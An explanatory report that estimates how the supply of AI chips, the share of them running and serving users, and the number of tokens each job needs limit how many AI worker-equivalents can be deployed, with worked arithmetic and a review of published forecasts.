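# Inference Hardware as a Limit on How Fast AI Labor Can Scale

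## What it means for inference hardware to limit AI labor

Inference hardware consists of the computer chips that run trained AI models. Each copy of a model takes up some of the chips' capacity while it works, so the supply of chips limits how much AI systems can do at one time, however capable the systems are. This limit matters most for AI labor, meaning work that AI systems do in place of people.

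Suppose a system that can do a remote worker's whole job appears tomorrow. Its developer can copy the software in minutes, but the number of jobs it can do this year depends on how many chips the developer owns or can rent, how many of them have power, what else they are used for, and how much computation one job takes. New orders will not raise that number quickly, because most of the chips that arrive this year were ordered before the system existed. Large computing projects take a long time to go from decision to working product, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the wait grows with the size of the project.

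The amount of AI labor that hardware can support could be very small or very large. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do virtually anything a human professional can do. It argues that if each copy needs a great deal of computation, only a few can run and the world at first looks almost the same as before. A hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would come close to doubling the US full-time workforce, which had 135 million workers in 2024.

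### Chips, tokens and memory

Training produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers called weights. Inference, or serving, is running the trained model to produce output. A developer can train a model once and then run many copies of it, limited by the number of chips it has. *Train once, deploy many*, an essay by the research group Epoch AI, treats this as the main economic difference between AI systems and people, because new ideas make both more productive but AI systems also gain from being copied.

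An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that training and inference both need. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are the leading examples. One such chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Because some chips are much faster than others, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The Epoch AI database *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

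Published totals for the number of AI chips and their combined computing power are easy to confuse. By the end of 2025, the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips, and all the AI chips sold by then added up to roughly 20 million H100e. The two figures match by coincidence and will diverge as newer, faster chips are added.

A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, about three quarters of an English word. A model reads the tokens of a request all together, then writes its answer one token at a time. To write each token, the hardware has to fetch the model's weights again from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with the chip. It also has to fetch a stored record of everything earlier in the session. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) analyzes both stages for one large open model and finds that arithmetic speed limits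 reading and memory speed limits writing. Serving many users together increases total output, because one fetch of the weights then yields a token for each user. The stored record grows as a session gets longer, which slows the writing.

An H100e counts only arithmetic, so it measures serving capacity imperfectly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Over the same year, 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so tracking H100e alone would have missed more than half of the growth in capacity.

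### When a constraint binds

A constraint is binding if relaxing it would raise output now, while relaxing the others would not. If a bakery has two bakers who can together shape 300 loaves an hour and an oven that can bake 200, the oven is the binding constraint, and hiring a third baker would not increase output. Adding a second oven would raise output to 300 loaves an hour. The bakers would then be the binding constraint, and a third oven would go unused.

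Hardware limits AI labor when one more running chip would soon be doing work that someone will pay for. Hardware is not the limit if companies are slow to reorganize around the AI system, or if the law reserves the jobs for people. Extra chips would then sit idle or go to some other use, and a count of chips would overstate how much AI labor the economy was about to get.

Chip production is itself limited by its slowest-growing step. Epoch AI judged that the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. More factory capacity for processors would have added few finished chips without more memory to package with them.

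A binding constraint on hardware usually raises its price. When buyers want more chip time than exists, its owners can charge more than it costs to supply. This excess, called scarcity rent, lasts until supply catches up. The price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Part of that rise may be scarcity rent, but the price alone isn't enough to determine how much.

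### From chips to workers

One identity connects the chips to the labor:

**W = S × o × f × q ÷ k**

W is a number of worker-equivalents. One worker-equivalent is the AI output that matches one full-time human worker, on tasks the AI can do.

| Symbol | Meaning | What it mainly depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Stock of chips, in H100e | Past orders, factory output, and whose chips count | 1,000,000 |
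| o | Fraction of the stock that is running | Electricity, buildings and installation time | 0.8 |
| f | Serving share: the fraction of running compute that serves users | How the developer weighs today's customers against research and training | 0.5 |
| q | Tokens per second from one serving H100e | Model size, session length, memory speed and serving software | 400 |
| k | Tokens per second that match one worker | The job, and how much the model must reason to do it | 40 |
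| W | Worker-equivalents | All of the above | 4,000,000 |

In the example, 800,000 of the million H100e are running, and half of those serve users. Those 400,000 produce 160 million tokens per second, enough for 4 million workers at 40 tokens per second each. The value of o comes from Epoch AI's reference case, in which about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 are in operation. The value of f comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates that OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference. The values of q and k are round numbers for illustration.

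*Counting AGIs* uses a simpler version that calculates the AGI population by dividing the available compute by the compute each AGI needs. The five-factor form does the same calculation in more detail, with S × o × f as the available compute and k ÷ q as the number of chips one worker-equivalent occupies, a tenth of an H100e in the example. The detail is useful because the evidence for each factor comes from a different source. Company accounts contain evidence of chip sales, the serving share is a management decision, and k can only be measured by watching models do actual jobs.

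Because the factors multiply, a tenfold error in k throws off the estimate as much as a tenfold error in the chip count, and it is much more likely. Epoch AI's uncertainty intervals for chip sales mostly span a factor of about two, while estimates of the tokens that match a day of human work can differ by a factor of ten or more.

The value of k can also jump when developers change how they build models. They can improve a model's answers by training a larger model or by letting the existing one run longer on each task. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if a new capability comes from using 100 times as much inference per task, the developer can at first run the model on only 1% as many tasks. In the example, k rises from 40 to 4,000 and the 4 million worker-equivalents shrink to 40,000, even though the chips and the headline capability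 are the same.

Estimates can be compared only if they treat working hours the same way. Because chips can run all day, k has to be averaged over 24 hours, so a job that takes 3.5 million tokens per working day needs about 40 tokens per second. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimated that an H100 could do one hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models could already do. At that rate, the roughly 4 million H100e that Nvidia had supplied by the end of 2024 could do 8 million hours of work every hour. If people work eight-hour days, that equals the daily work of 24 million people, not 8 million. This is a few percent of the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers.

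The other convention is what to count as a worker. Hardware tests often count concurrent agents, each of which is one continuously running session of a model working on tasks. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays real coding sessions to find the largest number of agents a system can sustain at a set speed. Running more agents on the same hardware slows each one, so the count depends on the speed the tester requires. For one model, the test uses targets of 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second. With k at 40, an agent that writes 60 tokens per second without pause counts as one and a half workers, and an agent at 20 counts as half a worker. If a company reports a million agents, readers therefore also need the agents' average speed to work out the number of workers.

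Which chips to count in S depends partly on a judgment about the future. *Counting AGIs* would count mainly the chips the AGI's developer already uses, because rivals will be competing for the rest and a government project would be wary of using outside hardware. Recent events are evidence against the first reason. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of a rival's data center, xAI's Colossus 1 with about 300,000 H100e, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. A developer whose system could do whole jobs could probably outbid many current users of chips, but outbidding all of them at once would drive up the price.

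Another risk is discounting twice. Epoch AI derives its figure of about 1.7 million H100e for OpenAI from the electrical capacity of the company's data centers at the end of 2025. Those chips already had power, so o is close to 1 for that count, and multiplying by 0.8 would wrongly exclude a fifth of the fleet.

### Two dates that forecasts confuse

The capability date is when a system that can do the job first exists. The deployment date is when enough hardware is running to use that system at a stated scale. The buildout lag is the time between the two dates.

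Most published forecasts estimate when AI will become capable of doing work. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers when various tasks would become feasible, meaning that a top laboratory could implement them within a year if it chose to. For the broadest milestone, they told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption." Even so, some respondents may have confused the two. The median date for automating every occupation was about 70 years later than the one for automating every task, although the two milestones are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but one possibility they raise is that respondents took the question about occupations to require actual adoption.

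The survey's definition depends on hardware as well as capability, because it requires machines to do every task "better and more cheaply" than people. Ord thinks the first human-level systems might cost more to run than the workers they match. Such a system would have the capability but would not meet the definition until improved chips or software made it cheaper to run than those workers.

More recent forecasts also predict when AI will first reach a given capability. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, an AI that the leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A system could meet that test with only enough hardware to serve one company's programmers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030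 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Passing a benchmark requires only enough chips to run the tests. Forecasts based on a training-compute threshold, the amount of training computation at which a capability supposedly appears, likewise predict when the first copy could run but not when there will be enough hardware for a million.

The length of the lag depends on how many worker-equivalents are needed. Going from the example's 4 million to 100 million requires 25 times the capacity. If the fleet triples every year, as Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI compute did in 2025, and the other factors stay constant, that takes just under three years. With Ord's hundredfold increase in inference per task, the starting point is 40,000 and the wait is about seven years. Better software would shorten both waits. A slower buildout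 would lengthen them, and tripling may be hard to sustain with AI investment already approaching $1 trillion a year.

### Who needs the number, and what it must include

Forecasters need W to estimate how a capability's effects will unfold after it arrives. Someone who expects mass unemployment in the year a remote-worker system appears is assuming, often without noticing, that k is small or S is very large.

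Governments planning for job loss can use the estimate to judge roughly how much warning they will have. Ord suggests that if the first human-level systems are expensive, researchers could have time to study them, and political leaders to see them demonstrated, before the systems change much. *Counting AGIs* considers a harsher case in which a war or a deliberate pause halts progress just as AGI arrives. If the halt came from a collapse of the chip supply chain, the hardware already built would cap the AI workforce, perhaps for years.

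Firms buying capacity have to do the same calculation on a smaller scale. Artificial Analysis argues that buyers need to know how many agents a system can serve at a speed users will accept, and that older benchmarks, which used artificial requests of fixed length, didn't measure this. A firm that plans to hand the work of 500 people to AI agents also has to measure k on its own tasks.

A complete estimate should state its date, whose chips it counts, whether those chips are sold or running, and what share of them serves users. It should also give the model and session length used to set q, the tasks and working hours used to set k, and a range that reflects the uncertainty. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates that the company could deploy about 7 million digital workers on tasks AI could already do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to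 around 300 million. The low end is the workforce of one very large corporation, and the high end is more than twice the number of full-time employees in the United States.

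## What training-compute timelines assume about running the finished system

Many forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive estimate when someone could afford to train it. The forecaster estimates how many arithmetic operations the training would take and projects how many one project could buy each year. The forecast is the first year when that project could buy enough. Suppose training would take 10³² operations with today's methods, and the largest project can afford 10²⁶, a millionth of that. If more spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms together multiply the effective budget by 3.6 each year, the project can afford the training in about 11 years. If they multiply it by 10.7 each year, it takes about six years.

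To estimate how many AI workers could be running by that date, forecasters have usually argued separately that the chips used to train a model can then run a great many copies of it. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends heavily on how many tokens it takes to do a worker's job.

### The biological anchors forecast

The best-known threshold forecast is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates when a project could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In practice, Cotra took this to mean economic growth ten times as fast as today's.

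The calculation starts with the cost of running the system. Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had put the human brain at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, on the reasoning that each synapse fires about once a second and each firing is worth one to ten operations. Cotra raised the figure tenfold, to 10¹⁶, mainly because the things people design tend to be less efficient than the things that evolve. This is the cost of one "subjective second", the time in which the system handles as much data as a person does in a second. The training requirement is then a product:

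**Training operations = F × H × KP^α**

F is the number of operations needed to run the system for one subjective second. H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds the system must work before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. The last term is the number of these stretches that training requires, and it grows with P, the number of weights. Cotra was least sure of H, which could be anything from one second to several years. The median training requirement ranges from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations, depending on H.

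Cotra used this formula for four of six "anchors" and estimated the other two by adding up computation in nature. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists the central estimates and the weight Cotra gave to each.

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The formula, with H up to about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
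| Genome | The formula, with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The formula, with H up to about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The formula, with H up to about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required for training every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. These assumptions gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

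*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reports that effective training compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, while the forecast had assumed 3.6-fold. Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, the input Cotra said she had researched least. With the measured rates, a later model in the same family gives a date of about 2030.

The compute needed to run the system enters this forecast only through F, so a system that takes more compute to run also takes more to train. The forecast does not consider it again when converting the training budget into a date. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview by Filan (2021), Cotra explained that the date when training becomes affordable stands in for the date of transformative AI. The system she had in mind would transform the economy "if many copies of it were deployed everywhere", and her reference point was a virtual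 worker about as cheap and as fast as a human one. Her reasons why the date might be later than the model suggests included shortages of data and training environments, but not a shortage of chips to run the copies.

At the report's own value of F, 10¹⁶ operations per second, a system would occupy five H100s, since each can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second at its peak. The roughly 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 could have run about 3 million such systems if they did nothing else and always ran at peak speed. That is several times the workforce of a large company, but about 2% of US full-time employment.

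Later threshold models kept the same structure. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines a compute requirement with projections of algorithmic progress, investment in training, and the cost of computation. Epoch AI describes the output as the date when transformative AI will be deployed, although these inputs determine when a developer could train it. Tom Davidson's takeoff report for Open Philanthropy explicitly made full automation of cognitive work conditional on being able to run enough copies of the AI.

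### Why copies looked plentiful

Holden Karnofsky argued in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that copies of a human-level system would be abundant. He assumed that the system would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computation used to train it could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for one year.

That result depends on each copy needing little compute to run. Performing 10³⁰ operations in a year would take about 16 million H100e at peak speed, roughly the whole fleet operating at the end of 2025. If each copy needed Cotra's 10¹⁶ operations per second instead of 10¹⁴, the same chips would run 3 million copies instead of 300 million. Karnofsky chose his figures to represent an early arrival, and noted that the report's central values would give even more copies because they raise training compute by much more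 than running compute. But those values also depend on a far larger stock of chips.

For language models, the argument can be derived without reference to the brain. A model with N weights uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition to process a token, which makes 2N operations. Training does the same calculation for each token, then works backward through the model to determine how to adjust every weight, which takes about 4N more operations. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for training data of D tokens.

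**Tokens that the training budget buys = 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D**

A developer with enough compute to train a model on D tokens has enough to run it on three times as many. This ratio doesn't depend on the model's size, N, because the compute needed for training and for running the model both grow in proportion to N. In models that use only some of their weights for each token, N counts the weights in use.

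The computation needed to train a model on 15 trillion tokens is enough for the finished model to process 45 trillion. If a worker-year takes 60 million tokens, that is 750,000 worker-years. If the training run took three months, the same chips can do that work in three months, matching 3 million people working at once. Sixty million tokens per worker-year is about eight tokens per second over a 2,000-hour working year, which is in the range of human reading, writing and inner speech.

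AI agents use tokens much faster than that because they reread files, check their work and abandon failed attempts. Doing a year of a human worker's tasks may take an agent 200 million to 2 billion tokens.

| Tokens per worker-year | Worker-years from 45 trillion tokens | Workers at once, after a three-month run |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 750,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 200 million | 225,000 | 900,000 |
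| 2 billion | 22,500 | 90,000 |

A common mistake is to use 2ND instead of 6ND for training compute, which implies that the same compute could generate only D tokens at inference and makes the estimated workforce three times too small. *Counting AGIs* gives the 2ND formula when it describes Davidson's estimate for GPT-4. But Davidson's figure of about 500 billion weights follows from a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations and 20 tokens per weight only if training takes 6ND operations. The rest of his estimate follows the derivation. The compute used to train on 10 trillion tokens can generate 30 trillion. Over a 115-day run, that is 3 million tokens per second, or 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each.

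The number of copies depends on D, so it rises as training uses more computation. A developer that trains a model with ten times the weights on ten times the data uses 100 times as much computation and can run ten times as many copies. Davidson's projection follows this pattern, with 3 million copies for the next generation of GPT and 30 million for the one after. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed instead that better algorithms would keep the cost per token flat, so the number of copies would grow as fast as computing power. He estimated perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects that the resources used for training could run millions of copies by about 2027, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

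Lukas Finnveden points out in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized* that, by the same relationship, if human-level AI arrives sooner, from a smaller training run, fewer copies of it can run on the training cluster. The correction that moved the biological anchors date from the 2050s to about 2030 therefore also implies less hardware for running the finished system, and so fewer copies, unless the better algorithms reduce the compute each copy needs.

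Finnveden also estimated a minimum output of 23 million tokens per second. He assumed that a quarter of the world's AI chips would run a human-level system, and that training it had taken a year of that much computing power. This matches the output of about 12 million workers at 60 million tokens per worker-year, or about 360,000 at 2 billion. He thought a quarter was probably too high, since many chips have too little memory to run a large model.

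### Slower decoding and longer reasoning

The derivation assumes that chips perform operations as fast when they run a model as when they train it. In practice they are slower when the model is writing output (decoding), because memory speed limits that stage. *Counting AGIs* cites an estimate that an H100 serving GPT-4 reaches about 15% of its theoretical limit. If the same chips reached 40% during training, the 3 million workers in the example would fall to about 1.1 million. This reduction is too large for agents that read far more than they write, because reading uses the chips about as efficiently as training does.

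Newer training methods such as reinforcement learning complicate the estimate in the other direction. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt tasks and reward the successful attempts. 6ND leaves out this part of the training computation if D counts only the original text. For a model trained this way, dividing the total number of training operations by 2N is safer.

The number of tokens per task matters more than either correction. Ryan Greenblatt argues in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* that developers may first match top human experts by letting a model reason at great length, and that the first such systems would then be expensive and few. His rough calculation uses dollars instead of tokens:

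1. OpenAI was spending about $5 billion a year on computation, or $570,000 an hour. If that triples every year, it reaches about $15 million an hour after three years.
2. A top expert costs $300 an hour, so $15 million would pay for 50,000 experts.
3. If the first AI systems cost ten times as much as the experts they match, the same money pays for 5,000 of them.
4. The systems can work about four hours for every hour a person works, which makes them equal to 20,000 experts.

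The tenfold cost in the third step is an assumption, and the number of systems is inversely proportional to it. If the systems cost the same as experts, there would be 200,000 of them, still far below Karnofsky's hundreds of millions. Greenblatt also leaves out any rise in chip prices, which would reduce the number. And since he assumes that the company devotes all of its computation to this use, 20,000 is closer to a maximum for the prices he chose.

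It is less clear how long the shortage would last. Greenblatt notes that GPT-4o mini was about 100 times cheaper than GPT-4, roughly as capable, and trained about a year and a half later, a gain of about 20-fold a year. He expects faster gains once AI is helping with the research. At 50-fold a year, 20,000 experts would become a million after one year. In a reply to a reader, he said the shortage would probably last three months or less, but to reach a million in that time, costs would have to fall about four times as fast as in the 50-fold case. If he is right about the three months, the shortage would hardly show in annual employment figures, though it could matter a lot for who gets to use the first systems.

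Finnveden and Greenblatt disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Finnveden expects the first AI systems that outproduce human researchers to do so through the quantity of tokens they generate, and one of the ways he lists is a single system thinking for a very long time. The same chips could be described as running a million mediocre thinkers or 20,000 excellent ones. If a job needs an excellent thinker, the smaller number is the relevant one for estimating how many workers AI could replace.

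### One cluster or all the world's chips

*Counting AGIs* applies several of these approaches and concludes that the first AGI population will probably be equivalent to between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions of human professionals, with most methods pointing toward the high end. Its estimates for 2030 span an even wider range. The figures below count about 13 tokens per second as one professional, except in the brain-based row, which does not use tokens.

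| Assumption about running cost | AGIs in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Cost per token rises in proportion to training compute | 7,800 |
| Chips slow down in proportion to the size of the model | 19.6 million |
| One AGI needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, like the brain | 22 million |
| Cost per token stays at GPT-4's level | 6.1 billion |

The lowest figure deserves little weight because it assumes that the ratio of training compute to compute per token stays at GPT-3's 900 billion to one. By the derivation above, that ratio is 3D, so the method in effect assumes that an AGI built in 2030 will train on no more text than GPT-3 did in 2020, about 300 billion tokens. The essay describes this as its least appealing method. The highest figure assumes that better algorithms will offset all the extra compute needed to run a much larger model. The two middle figures are more believable, but they assume that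 an AGI needs no more tokens than a person. The essay allows for systems that need up to 10,000 times as many, which would cut 19.6 million to about 2,000.

All of these estimates count only the computing power that one developer would have. A commenter on the essay objected that a company whose AI could do any remote job would earn so much from each chip that it could outbid every other cloud customer. If two companies had such a system, they would bid against each other, but the chips would run AGI whichever company won. On this view, the estimates should divide the world's stock of chips.

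Another commenter replied that the money has to come from customers, who need time to decide to buy, and that existing contracts already commit much of the world's capacity. The essay's authors agreed that the developer would get access to more chips over time, but said it wasn't obvious how fast. The objector accepted that there would be a delay but doubted that anything done during it would change what came afterward.

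The two sides mostly describe different dates. In the first weeks the developer has little more than its own chips, and after a year or two it has whatever it could rent or buy. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents out of roughly 16 million operating worldwide, so using all the world's chips instead of one leading developer's would multiply the workforce by about nine. Raising the assumed number of tokens per worker-year from 60 million to 2 billion has a larger effect, dividing the workforce by 33.

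## Counting the chips and the tokens they can serve

The whole stock of chips could produce S × q tokens per second if every chip ran and served users, where S is the size of the stock in H100e and q is the tokens per second that one H100e can serve. Estimating q is much harder than estimating S. In Epoch AI's calculation for one large open model, q falls 40-fold from short requests to long coding sessions on the same chips.

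### The stock of chips

Chip designers rarely say how many AI chips they have sold, but they report revenue. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing revenue by estimated prices. For the first quarter of 2025, it estimates that Nvidia sold about $19.3 billion of B200s, its main product at the time, at about $37,000 each, or 521,000 chips. A B200 performs 8-bit operations about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the quarter's B200 sales added the equivalent of 1.3 million H100s to the stock.

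An error in the price directly affects the chip count. If the average B200 had sold for $45,000, the same revenue would mean 428,000 chips, just below Epoch AI's 90% range of 444,000 to 609,000 for that quarter.

The same method works for Google's TPUs, because Broadcom, which supplies them, publishes accounts. It works less well for Huawei and Amazon, whose chip counts Epoch AI has to estimate from other evidence. Epoch AI warns against taking its ranges for Huawei too literally, and it gives none for Amazon. Their chips made up only about an eighth of the total through September 2025, so even a large error in these counts would change S only slightly.

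Adding up the quarterly estimates gives the totals below. The last row is a projection.

| Year | H100e sold | Growth in sales | Stock at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 million | | 0.28 million |
| 2023 | 1.3 million | 4.6× | 1.6 million |
| 2024 | 5.3 million | 4.1× | 6.9 million |
| 2025 | about 14 million | 2.7× | about 21 million |
| 2026 | about 35 million | 2.5× (assumed) | about 56 million |

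Published totals for 2025 differ mainly because they stop at different dates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives more than 15 million H100e. The quarterly table adds up to 16.5 million by September 2025 and 18.1 million with the fourth quarter, though the fourth-quarter data omit most of Nvidia's and Broadcom's sales. Epoch AI later counted 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips by the end of the year, which fills most of that gap, and a rough allowance for the missing TPUs and AMD chips brings the total to about 21 million. As a check, those 3.4 million chips equal about 8.7 million H100e, and Epoch AI puts them at roughly 40% of the supply, which implies a total of about 22 million. The usual figure of 20 million is therefore slightly low, but well within the uncertainty.

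The growth rate needs a larger correction. Epoch AI's figure of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1, comes from a line fitted to quarterly sales since 2022. That period includes 2023, when sales surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, at a rate Epoch AI puts at roughly sixfold a year. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly sales have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

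The stock will end 2026 at about 56 million H100e if sales that year are 2.5 times those of 2025, or at 69 million if the stock itself grows 3.3-fold. The difference is nearly twice the world's whole stock at the end of 2024. The lower growth rate fits the recent data better, and it lengthens the example's wait for 100 million worker-equivalents from just under three years to about three and a half.

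One supplier's results are consistent with the projection. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Venkat Somala and You) estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100e, in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. If worldwide sales followed the 2.5-fold path, they were between 7 and 8 million H100e that quarter, and Broadcom's share was about 25%. Google's TPUs made up 20% of sales a year earlier.

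These totals include every chip since 2022, with none subtracted for retirement. Retirement has hardly mattered so far, because old chips are slow and few. Scrapping every A100 and A800 on Epoch AI's list, the oldest Nvidia chips it tracks, would reduce the 2025 stock by less than 2%. Location matters more for estimating what a particular country could do. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Some of the chips also still lacked power or a building at the end of each year.

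### What limits chip production

An AI chip combines parts from several factories. A foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, prints the processor on a silicon wafer with one of its most advanced manufacturing processes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, which is a stack of memory chips. A factory then mounts the processor and the memory on a shared base with very dense wiring, a step called advanced packaging.

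In 2023 and 2024, packaging was the scarcest of these inputs. TSMC roughly doubled its packaging capacity in 2024 and again in 2025. It could do this because packaging lines are simpler than wafer factories and can go into existing buildings. By late 2025, memory may have become the scarcest input. Before 2026 began, SK Hynix and Micron had sold all the high-bandwidth memory they expected to make that year. Ordinary computer memory also became scarcer and more expensive, which fits this explanation because the two kinds compete for the same factories.

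Wafer supply was probably almost as tight as memory supply. In January 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that customers saw its silicon as the bottleneck. That may have been true of some products, particularly those moving to TSMC's newest processes. Memory is the more likely limit for the industry as a whole in 2026, because each new chip needs much more of it. A GB200 has about 186 gigabytes and a GB300 about 288, so the memory for a million GB200s is enough for only about 650,000 GB300s.

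When memory is the limit, an H100e count can be misleading. In Epoch AI's data, a GB200 and a GB300 have the same 8-bit speed, about 2.5 H100e. If Nvidia used a fixed supply of memory to make GB300s instead of GB200s, its output in H100e would fall by a third. But the amount of AI work its chips could do might not fall, since that often depends on memory.

New factories take years to build. TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Wei said that a plant takes two to three years to build and that TSMC's 2026 investment would add almost nothing to that year's output and only a little to 2027's. If an AI that could do whole jobs appeared at the end of 2026 and every supplier immediately began building, most of the extra chips would arrive in 2029 or later.

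Output can grow faster than the number of factories because manufacturers can move existing capacity from phones and other products to AI chips, and designers can get more computing power from each chip. In one quarter, the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by 65% while its shipments measured in H100e doubled, so each TPU was on average about 20% faster than in the quarter before. A forecaster who assumes that H100e can grow only as fast as wafer production will underestimate S.

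### Why reading and writing have different limits

Engineers call the reading stage prefill and the writing stage decode. During prefill, the model starts building the stored record of the session, called the KV cache.

Epoch AI modeled both stages for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model has 1 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. The hardware is a GB200 rack, in which 72 chips work as one machine. The rack can perform 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations and read 576 terabytes from memory each second. In the basic case, each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back.

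For each stage, Epoch AI calculates how long the arithmetic would take and how long it would take to move the data. A chip can do both at once, fetching the weights for the next layer of the model while it works on the current one, so the stage takes about as long as the slower of the two:

**Stage time = max(arithmetic time, memory time)**

**Arithmetic time = operations ÷ operations per second**

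**Memory time = bytes moved ÷ bytes per second**

Reading a token takes two operations per weight in use, or 64 billion operations, so 8,000 tokens take 512 trillion. The rack does that in 0.7 milliseconds and spends another 0.2 milliseconds on attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it, for a total of 0.9 milliseconds per user. The rack also has to fetch the weights from memory. At 4 bits each they take up 500 gigabytes, and fetching them takes about 0.9 milliseconds, but one fetch serves all users. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes 90 milliseconds and the fetch about one, so arithmetic limits how fast the rack can read.

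During writing, fetching the weights 1,000 times takes 868 milliseconds. Over the whole answer, each user adds 0.5 milliseconds for fetching session records and 0.3 milliseconds for arithmetic. With 100 users, moving data takes 918 milliseconds and arithmetic takes 30, so memory speed limits writing.

Operators use this difference in a technique called chunked prefill, in which the rack does the arithmetic for the next group's reading while it waits for memory during the current group's writing. A full cycle for B users then takes either 1.2 × B milliseconds of arithmetic or 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds of memory time, whichever is longer.

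| Users at once | Arithmetic | Memory | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 ms | 919 ms | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 1,000 | 1,200 ms | 1,369 ms | 730,000 | 730 |
| 2,000 | 2,400 ms | 1,869 ms | 833,000 | 417 |

Going from 100 users to 1,000 multiplies the rack's output by nearly seven. Beyond about 1,200 users, arithmetic becomes the limit, and adding more users slows everyone down without raising output. Epoch AI puts this point at about 870 users. Its estimate uses 0.5 milliseconds for the arithmetic for writing, but elsewhere it gives 0.3, which is the figure the model's dimensions imply.

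Speculative decoding raises output further. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. Each correct guess saves the large model one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of writing tokens for a given number of users but doesn't speed up reading the prompt, so the gain on a whole request is 1.6- to 2-fold. It also stops helping once arithmetic is the limit.

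### From the model to real racks

The table's figures assume perfect hardware and perfect overlap between reading and writing. In practice the overlap is incomplete, because the rack has to run attention separately for each user's session. Allowing for that, Epoch AI estimates 610,000 to 640,000 tokens per second for a GB200 rack.

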